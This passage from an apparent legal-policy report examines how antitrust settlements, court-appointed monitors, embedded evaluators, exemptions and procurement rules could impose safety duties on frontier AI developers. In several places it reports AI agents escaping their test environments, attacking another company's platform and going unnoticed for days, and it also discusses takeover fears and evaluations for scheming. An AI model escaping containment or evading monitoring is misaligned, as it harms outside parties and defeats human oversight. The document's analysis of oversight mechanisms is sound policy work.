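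Officials would first need a deal they could challenge. Britain's competition authority concluded that none of the three partnerships qualified for investigation under its merger rules. In the United States, news reports in late 2024 described a broad FTC investigation of Microsoft that covered cloud computing, software licensing and AI. In 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining Google's agreement with Character.AI, a chatbot company whose founders Google had hired. An investigation lets officials look for evidence on information sharing or safety, but it is not yet a case with terms to negotiate.

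### The terms on which OpenAI restructured

OpenAI's restructuring shows what officials can obtain when a company needs their consent. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California. By 2025 it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a company that could raise money more easily. Investors were pressing it to finish, and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could cut its promised funding by billions of dollars if the restructuring wasn't complete by the end of the year.

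Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, supervise charities and can sue to stop a nonprofit from misusing its assets, so OpenAI needed to satisfy both. Neither accused it of breaking antitrust law. On 28 October 2025 Jennings stated that she did not object, subject to a list of commitments, and Bonta announced a memorandum of understanding with the company.

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which kept about 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the power to appoint and remove its directors. "PBC" means public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The main safety commitments were these:

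- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and not to the company. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models.
- The committee can require changes to reduce a model's risks, and can halt a release even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
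- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.
- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the company's board.
- The company must notify Delaware's attorney general in advance of significant changes to its governance.

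California's memorandum also committed OpenAI to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers and others, and Bonta secured a promise that the company would stay in the state.

The power to halt a release is stronger than anything in SB 53 or the CAISI agreements. But the terms mostly set out who makes decisions and place few requirements on those people. They don't require any tests or an outside assessor. The committee also doesn't have to publish its decisions, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has ever delayed a model. The rule that directors may consider only the mission is nearly impossible to check, because a director can always describe a commercial choice as good for humanity. When the terms took effect, Kolter was the only member of the foundation's board who was not also on the company's board.

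The terms are harder to enforce than a consent decree. No judge entered them as an order, so OpenAI would not be in contempt if it broke them. An attorney general would have to go to court, prove the breach or a misuse of charitable assets, and ask for a remedy. Officials had most of their bargaining power before the restructuring, when OpenAI could not safely proceed without them. Unwinding the restructuring now would affect thousands of employees and investors, so a threat to do it is less believable.

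In July 2026, during the arrangement's first year, hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's online platform, and OpenAI took days to notice, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The committee's strongest power under the 2025 terms is to halt a release, which does little about harm that a model causes during testing. Bonta, who had promised to watch OpenAI closely, filed his lawsuit against the company in November.

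### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Three days before Bonta's lawsuit, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI business and the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to oversee OpenAI's safety. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, is one of the nonprofits' lawyers.

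The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law covers much more than competition. A practice can be "unlawful" because it breaks some other statute, or "unfair" even if no other statute forbids it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence. The plaintiffs want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models.

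Much of their evidence comes from the companies. The complaint quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It also cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes very badly. Such statements help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they don't establish that developing a model is illegal.

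To sue under this law, a private party must also have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held, in a case the state's medical association brought against the insurer Aetna, that an organization can meet this test by diverting resources to respond to the practice. The nonprofits may be able to do the same. But California judges can decline cases that would require them to make complex economic policy, and a judge asked to freeze an industry's research would have good reason to decline.

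A settlement could require less than a freeze, such as outside testing or a shared standard for reporting incidents. Because the complaint is about danger, these terms would not need a contrived link to competition. The suit also covers more frontier developers than any other case. But the drafters would have to keep each company's duties separate, because a private antitrust suit, described in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), already accuses four of the defendants of agreeing to slow AI development. The nonprofits have little bargaining power until a judge lets their case proceed.

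### The strongest vehicle

Of the existing cases, California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best suited to a safety term. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, so a duty to monitor tests and let an outsider check them would directly address the complaint. As a public official, he doesn't have to show that he lost money. If the parties settled through a court judgment, OpenAI would risk contempt by breaking it. The judgment could also include OpenAI's 2025 commitments and add the deadlines, outside testers and duty to report to the state that they lack.

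A safety term that California Attorney General Rob Bonta obtained through his power to supervise charities would bind only OpenAI. Anthropic and Google were never charities, so he would need evidence of their own violations to sue them. OpenAI would probably resist any term that slowed it down but did not apply to its rivals. The state would also have to pay for experts who understood the safety tests, and Congress could pass a law that overrode state regulation of AI.

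No current federal antitrust case contains an allegation that would support requiring independent testing before release. The Google search judgment could support stricter security rules for companies that receive Google's data, and a challenge to an AI partnership could support limits on access to unreleased models.

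## Supervising a settlement after it is signed

If California and OpenAI settled their lawsuit, the state would need people who could tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promises. Few government lawyers can judge whether a system for monitoring AI agents works. Several orders against technology companies assign this job to outsiders. The drafter has to decide who the outsiders are, who pays them, what they may see, who receives their findings, how long the order lasts and what the penalty is for a breach.

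| | Microsoft, 2002 | Facebook, 2012 | Facebook, 2020 | Google search, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Three software experts | An accounting firm that Facebook picked and the FTC approved | An assessor that needs FTC approval | Five outside experts |
| Who pays | Microsoft | Facebook | Facebook | Google |
| What the monitor sees | Source code, records, staff | Mostly what Facebook supplied | The privacy program, but managers' word can't be the main evidence | Source code, algorithms, documents |
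| Who gets the reports | The plaintiffs | The FTC, automatically for the first report and on request afterward | The FTC and a committee of Facebook's board | The plaintiffs |
| Length | Five years, later eight and a half | 20 years, replaced in 2020 | 20 years | Six years |

The company paid for the monitor in every case. That matters less than it seems, as long as the company can't choose the monitor alone, cut the budget or end the monitor's work.

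### Microsoft's technical committee

The 2002 consent decree settled the Justice Department's case over how Microsoft had protected its Windows monopoly. It required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows computers use to exchange data with Microsoft's servers, so that other companies could write server software that worked with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did. Microsoft chose one member of the technical committee, the plaintiffs chose another, and those two chose the third. The committee had an office on Microsoft's campus, could interview company staff and eventually employed several dozen people.

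Microsoft's first manuals for the protocols were badly incomplete. The committee's engineers found this out by trying to write working software from the manuals alone. They logged each error, and the judge received regular reports on how many were still open. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite the manuals, which eventually occupied several hundred employees and contractors.

The delay prolonged the decree, which was due to expire in November 2007. Microsoft agreed to extend the protocol terms by two years. A group of states then asked the court to extend the remaining terms, which Microsoft and the Justice Department opposed. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly sided with the states in January 2008, reasoning that the decree's terms were meant to work together and had never been able to. A further extension moved the expiration to May 2011.

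William Page and Seldon Childers, in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* (2007), called the protocol term by far the hardest to implement. No licensee used it to seriously challenge Windows, and the strongest competition came from the web and smartphones. The Justice Department credited the decree with giving those rivals room to grow, but that is hard to prove. The committee did settle smaller disputes without a trial. In 2007, for example, Microsoft agreed to change Windows Vista after Google complained that it favored Microsoft's own desktop search.

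The committee's method would suit AI better than its timetable would. Its engineers could get a definite answer by testing whether software written from the manuals worked. An assessor could check an AI developer's safety tests in a similar way, by rerunning them. But the decree kept the committee's findings out of court and barred its members from testifying. Although this may have made Microsoft's staff more candid, officials who wanted to prove a breach had to gather the evidence again. That would be a poor rule for AI, because an agent's escape from a test environment may happen only once. An AI decree should at least let officials use the original logs in court.

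### The Google committee's first year

The Google committee spent much of 2026 getting started. Judge Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January. According to PYMNTS, the Justice Department nominated Tammy Savage, who chairs the committee; a coalition of states led by Colorado nominated Gerry Campbell; and Google nominated Professor John Abowd. Google argued that members should work part-time, with pay closer to that of expert witnesses.

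The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) gives the chronology. The committee's members, the plaintiffs and Google took until 30 March to agree on contracts covering services, confidentiality and indemnity. Google sent its first draft of the contract on access to source code in mid-April. The committee submitted its first invoices on 8 April and received payment 20 days later. It also asked Google for an interview with someone who knew about data security. By early May, a month later, Google had not named anyone.

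Mehta then approved the committee's last two members, Yale professor Dirk Bergemann and technology executive CJ Saretto, Courthouse News reported in *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. The plaintiffs did not expect competitors to receive any data before late fall 2026.

Mehta had expected the committee to take a year to set up, and he chose a six-year term partly for that reason. But a frontier developer may release several models in a year. A drafter could save months by naming the monitor in the settlement and attaching the signed contracts.

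The parties are still negotiating the committee's independence. The plaintiffs approve its budget and staff, and Google gets advance notice of each hire. In June Mehta decided that Google deserved more information about the committee, but he worried about a "battle royale" between the two, according to May (2026), in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. In August the parties were still discussing who would cover the staff's legal risks. A Justice Department filing that month also set out a rule barring staff who testify from disclosing the substance of the committee's analysis or recommendations.

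Competitors also want influence over the committee. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a blueprint for it, with contributors who included employees of the rival search engine DuckDuckGo and the advertising company adMarketplace. Their knowledge is useful, but they would also gain from a committee that was hard on Google. Committee members must not have worked recently for Google or its rivals, and an AI decree should copy that rule.

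### Facebook's assessors

The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook came from a complaint that the company had told users they could keep information private and then let others see it. The order banned such misrepresentations and required a privacy program, with an outside assessment every two years.

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed the program from February 2015 to February 2017 and found that the controls were working effectively. In December 2015, Facebook learned from *The Guardian* that a researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The public could not have learned this from the assessment. The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after newspapers reported the scale of the leak, which affected up to 87 million people.

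Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, warned in a 2016 study that the FTC's assessments are not audits. An auditor applies an outside standard, while an assessor checks whether controls largely defined by the company exist and operate. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray examined the reports and found that assessors often relied on statements by the company's managers. A safety order would have the same weakness if it required a developer to follow its own framework and hire someone to confirm that it had.

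In July 2019 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Facebook of breaching the order, partly by letting app developers collect data about users' friends after telling users that this had stopped. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, then by far the largest privacy penalty anywhere and about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that the deal left Facebook's business model unchanged and protected its executives from claims.

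The replacement order, which a judge approved in April 2020, bars the assessor from relying primarily on managers' assertions and requires Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally, among other fixes. In 2023 the FTC announced that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program, a much less favorable assessment than the one in 2017. This is only one comparison, but it fits the idea that the wording of the assessor's duties matters.

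The size of the FTC's Facebook penalty is a poor guide for AI cases. The FTC could threaten billions of dollars in penalties because Facebook's conduct affected many millions of users, whereas a developer that skips one required test has committed few violations, however dangerous its model.

### Changing or ending an order

A company that wants a judge to loosen a decree must usually show a significant change in facts or law and propose a modification that fits the change. The Supreme Court set this test in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), and added that a change the parties expected when they signed ordinarily does not justify a modification. Everyone expects AI models to improve, so neither side could easily get a decree modified because of progress alone. Officials who wanted tougher safety tests later would therefore need a clause like the one in the Bell decree.

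A decree is at greater risk when the government no longer wants it. In 2018 the Justice Department began reviewing nearly 1,300 old antitrust judgments, and judges ended hundreds of them at its request. Congress can also replace a decree by statute, as the Telecommunications Act of 1996 did with the decree that broke up the Bell System. But a judge has to approve a request from the parties to end a decree, and other plaintiffs can oppose it. The Microsoft decree lasted beyond its original term partly because the states wanted to keep it when the Justice Department did not. Having several states as plaintiffs may protect a safety requirement better than a late expiry date would.

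An FTC order is easier to change, because the Commission can reopen it without a judge. The Commission must believe that the facts or the law have changed, or that the public interest requires changing the order, and courts give it broad discretion to decide what the public interest is. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the Commission to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or end any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

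According to Inside Privacy, the first order to be set aside was one against Rytr, a small company whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews. The Commission had accused Rytr in 2024 of giving people a tool for deceiving consumers, and the company agreed to stop offering the review service. The order became final on 16 December 2024, over the dissents of two commissioners, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. On 22 December 2025, the Commission set aside the entire order in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*.

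The Commission's main reason was that the original complaint had not described a violation. Some customers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew anyone was using them to deceive, or even that anyone had published them. Rytr consented and waived its right to notice and to 30 days to reply, so nobody in the proceeding defended the order.

The Commission's reasoning in the Rytr case is a problem for safety terms. Most worries about dangerous models concern what a user might do with them, and the Commission has now rejected an order based on that kind of possibility. An order based on a developer's own deception would be less likely to be overturned. The Commission promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited its order against DoNotPay, which had marketed a "robot lawyer". But a later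 majority could still decide that an order is no longer in the public interest, even if the original complaint was sound.

### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

Two frontier developers have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their offices without being ordered to. Both had made public promises after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

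Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they use the tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls into one. It compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't decide what its examiners may report.

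METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the uses and limits of such access. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data and interviews from mid-August to late October, mostly before the embedded arrangement began. Anthropic had told the public in August that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that the private version of Anthropic's report made this claim less confidently. METR used that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, which an outsider could not have done from public documents.

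Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that fact and say which conclusions depended on the missing material, but readers still have to take its word for what that material showed. Anthropic defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster, which is a safety argument as well as a commercial one.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ:

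- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.
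- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it takes no payment, and that OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for more access. It may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about such models. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report.
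- **Goodfire** will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

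### What a court order would add

The largest gain from a court-appointed monitor would be that the developer could no longer choose its examiner or set the examiner's limits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Under a decree, the government would nominate the monitor and a judge would appoint them. If the developer refused to hand over a document, the monitor could take the dispute to the judge, whereas Anthropic could decline METR's requests during METR's study of Anthropic's research speed.

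A judge could also settle arguments over redactions. The monitor would file the full report under seal, the developer would propose cuts, and the judge would decide what the public could read. Officials would see the full report either way. This arrangement would suit a safety order much better than the ban on publishing results about internal models, since OpenAI's agents escaped during testing. A decree could also let the monitor interview any employee without asking the company first, as Microsoft's committee could.

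METR can publish a warning about a weak safeguard, but only the developer can decide to fix it. If a decree required the safeguard, a court could order the developer to fix it and hold the developer in contempt if it refused.

A court order would not, however, supply the scientific methods needed to assess safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that an outsider could verify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Microsoft's engineers could test a manual by building from it, but a monitor told to confirm that a model is "aligned" would have no comparable test and would probably end up assessing paperwork, as Facebook's assessors did. The decree should assign the monitor narrower questions, such as whether the developer's monitoring system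 covers every training run and how often it catches planted misbehavior.

A voluntary evaluator such as METR can follow a surprising result anywhere within its agreed access, whereas a court's monitor could act only within the terms of the decree. A settlement should therefore forbid the developer from using a monitor's appointment as a reason to cut back its existing arrangements with evaluators. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

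## Offering antitrust relief in exchange for safety commitments

AI developers that want to cooperate on safety may face antitrust suits if they do, so the government could offer to protect them from liability for a defined kind of cooperation as long as they meet certain duties. In a settlement, a company accepts duties to end a case, whereas here it would accept them to avoid liability in future cases. The government made a similar trade in wartime, when it postponed antitrust suits solely to secure war production.

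Companies would have a strong reason to keep their safety commitments if their antitrust protection depended on them. Suppose Congress shielded OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from antitrust suits while they planned joint responses to dangerous incidents, provided that each company reported its own incidents to CAISI within 72 hours. If Google held back a report, it would lose the shield, and any customer harmed by the cooperation could sue for three times the loss, so the government would not have to bring the case itself.

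### The request for a waiver

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the idea a public issue on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

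Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first accept embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Only the second step raised a serious antitrust problem, and Amodei called parts of it "legally challenging".

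Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. An American waiver would not resolve the antitrust question abroad, because Europe has no authority that grants them, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Altman promised the same day to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Two days later he said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

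On 15 September FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies took their request to Congress and federal regulators, and the administration called it "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers to competitors, as reported in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described the exemption they sought as broad, although Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

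The White House accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it does not protect companies from antitrust liability if they later coordinate. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known of and approved their scheme to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court ruled that tacit approval could not give them immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain it.

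### Why an agreed slowdown is the hard case

Developers can already cooperate in many ways. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, lists several forms of cooperation in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), including testing each other's models, reporting near misses and pooling computing power. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

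Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, usually including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means that they will not hear any justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could easily look like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The risk is high if developers sign a formal pact, but there is no agreement to challenge if each decides for itself whether to pause. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

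Verification and penalties for defectors would make a pause credible, and they would also help a plaintiff prove that the developers had made an agreement.

Courts may not accept safety as a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient toward a pause if a failed test triggers it and an outsider monitors it, since most of the people a dangerous model puts at risk are not its customers.

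### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that they claim the slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

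According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies saw the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

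A public exchange can amount to an illegal agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a theater chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy because each distributor went along knowing that the chain had invited the others. But a company may lawfully copy a rival on its own initiative, and under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) a complaint fails if it alleges only parallel conduct.

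Lehane's remark is therefore probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, though much depends on what the companies were working on. Comparing test methods is different from agreeing when to release a model. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better a product such as ChatGPT would have been without the alleged agreement. Press coverage had reported no ruling in the case by early December 2026.

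If the companies settled, a judge would have to find the terms fair, reasonable and adequate for the class, after notice and a hearing. The defendants would have to notify federal and state officials, who could object. The tests in *Local No. 93* could also allow a term under which each developer sets its own pace and keeps its own outside evaluators, because separate decisions would replace the alleged joint one. But they would not allow a promise to keep slowing down together, which would prolong the conduct that the plaintiffs call illegal.

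A settlement with safety terms would not give the companies the waiver that Amodei requested. It would release the class's existing claims, but the Justice Department could still sue, and so could customers harmed by a later agreement. The plaintiffs also have little reason to use their bargaining power on safety, since they are suing to get better products sooner.

### Four routes to protection

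Three existing procedures offer some protection, and Congress could create a fourth.

| Route | Protection | Conditions | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states that it does not currently intend to sue | Only the limits that the companies write into their own plan | The request and the reply |
| Cooperative research law | Rule of reason, and single damages for ventures that give notice | None | A short notice naming the members and aims |
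| Section 708 agreement | A defense to federal, state and private antitrust suits | Yes, in the agreement | Notices of meetings and the Attorney General's findings |
| New statute | Whatever Congress grants | Whatever Congress requires | Whatever Congress requires |

**Business review letters** are the simplest route. Companies describe a plan in writing, and the Justice Department replies by saying whether it currently intends to challenge it. In July 2020 it told Eli Lilly and five other drug companies that it did not intend to challenge their exchange of information about manufacturing antibody treatments for COVID-19. The companies had promised not to share prices. Such promises work as conditions because the letter covers only the plan as described. But the department can change its mind, and the letter does not bind the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented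 *Buist*.

The **National Cooperative Research and Production Act**, which dates from 1984, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify both antitrust agencies within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff can recover only actual damages for the disclosed conduct. The agencies don't approve the venture, so they can't attach duties to it. A joint program to test models for dangerous abilities would fit the Act well. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover an agreed slowdown. It also excludes most restrictions on a member's other research, so a testing venture could not easily add a limit on training.

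Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closest to trading antitrust relief for safety commitments. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official with delegated power, must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. The official can then invite companies to develop a voluntary agreement. A federal employee attends the meetings, which are transcribed in full and open to interested people unless the official closes them. The Attorney General must consult the FTC chair and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

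A company that follows an agreement's terms has a defense in antitrust suits, including private ones, unless the plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. An agreement among AI developers could therefore include testing and reporting duties, and a developer that ignored them would risk losing its defense.

Officials have used section 708 mostly to increase supply, as the Federal Emergency Management Agency did for medical goods in 2020 and the Energy Department did for nuclear fuel in 2025. Using it for an agreement to share warnings about escaped AI agents would be a modest extension, but using it for an agreement to slow AI development would be a much larger one. Opponents could argue that holding back American models weakens national defense. An administration that calls the companies' request an attempt to keep out competitors is also unlikely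 to start the process.

A new statute could avoid these problems. The Export Trading Company Act of 1982 is a model for attaching conditions. The Commerce Department, with the Attorney General's agreement, certifies specified export activities and may impose terms. A holder that stays within its certificate is safe from government suits and treble damages, though people it harms can still sue for their actual losses. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is simpler because it exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats without requiring a certificate, but it is temporary and lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025.

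Congress could also order developers to slow down. Felstead argues that a duty to stop development at specified thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with others who obey it. Amodei moved in this direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation with five elements, including mandatory audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

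### Whether to offer the bargain

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that developers racing each other have a reason to cut corners on safety if they expect their rivals to do so, and that fear of antitrust suits deters the cooperation that could stop this. The fear matters even if a company would win, because the case might take years. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only released ones, possibly because of this fear.

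He would have Congress extend the cooperative research law to output limits tied to specific dangers, through an open process with time limits and review. In the meantime, the agencies could issue guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on competitor collaborations in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026. Ferguson's doubts about an exemption therefore do not necessarily extend to clearer guidance. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, told the agencies that collaboration on AI can help competition. But it would judge a collaboration by whether it restricts output or suppresses innovation, which an agreed slowdown would do almost by definition.

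In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), published in the *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao reject the exemption and call the companies' request for it a ruse. They propose a structure for safety talks that would serve until Washington provides real leadership. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) finds reason for suspicion even if Amodei is sincere. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it proposed a slowdown, which could protect its lead.

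Critics of the exemption are right to object to a slowdown whose terms the companies write themselves. Their objection is much weaker against sharing incident reports and test methods, which need not limit what anyone sells. Developers can discuss these under present law, preferably with a government official as chair, a published agenda and a rule against discussing prices or release dates. Clear guidance would probably be enough to get developers to share this information, so the government shouldn't give up much in exchange.

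An antitrust exemption for agreements to limit development should carry stricter conditions. Each developer should have to give its training logs to an outside assessor, and smaller developers should have a say in the terms, since limits that a leading company can tolerate may ruin a newcomer. Every company should remain free to be more cautious than the group. The exemption should also expire after a year or so unless officials renew it. Amodei's argument for slowing down depends on using the time for safety research, so companies would have to show at renewal that they had used it that way.

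## The legal limits on safety conditions in government contracts

The government can attach safety conditions to its purchases without Congress changing antitrust law. A condition is easiest to defend when it concerns the product the agency is buying, and harder to defend the further it reaches into the supplier's other business.

### Where the power comes from

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court wrote that the government may choose its suppliers and set its terms much as a private buyer does. That power belongs first to Congress, so an official needs authority from Congress to add a condition.

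Congress sometimes sets a contract condition itself, by statute. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires the information technology that agencies buy to be usable by people with disabilities. Tillipman treats Section 508 as the template for an AI mandate, because vendors found it cheaper to make every product accessible than to maintain a separate federal version. The defense authorization act for 2026 told the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI systems it buys. But no statute requires every federal supplier of AI models to test them for dangerous abilities.

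Where Congress has not legislated, presidents rely on the Procurement Act of 1949, which created the General Services Administration after a commission found widespread waste in federal buying. The Act lets the president "prescribe policies and directives" that the president considers necessary to carry it out and that are consistent with it. Most of the litigation is about how much authority this gives the president.

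An agency can also set conditions for a single purchase. It may restrict competition "only to the extent necessary" to meet its needs, or as another law authorizes, and a company that wants to bid can challenge a condition that goes further. Agencies turn conditions they use often into standard clauses. The General Services Administration set out to do this in 2026 with its clause for large language models.

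Conditions can gain firmer authority over time. Tillipman gives the example of FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services. It began as guidance from the White House budget office, became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and was later written into statute.

### Anti-discrimination orders since 1941

Presidents began setting social conditions for contractors in 1941, when Franklin Roosevelt barred racial discrimination in defense work. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* explains that the wartime orders rested on the president's powers as commander-in-chief. In 1961 President Kennedy added a duty to take affirmative action, and in 1965 President Johnson issued Executive Order 11246, which governed contractors' hiring for decades.

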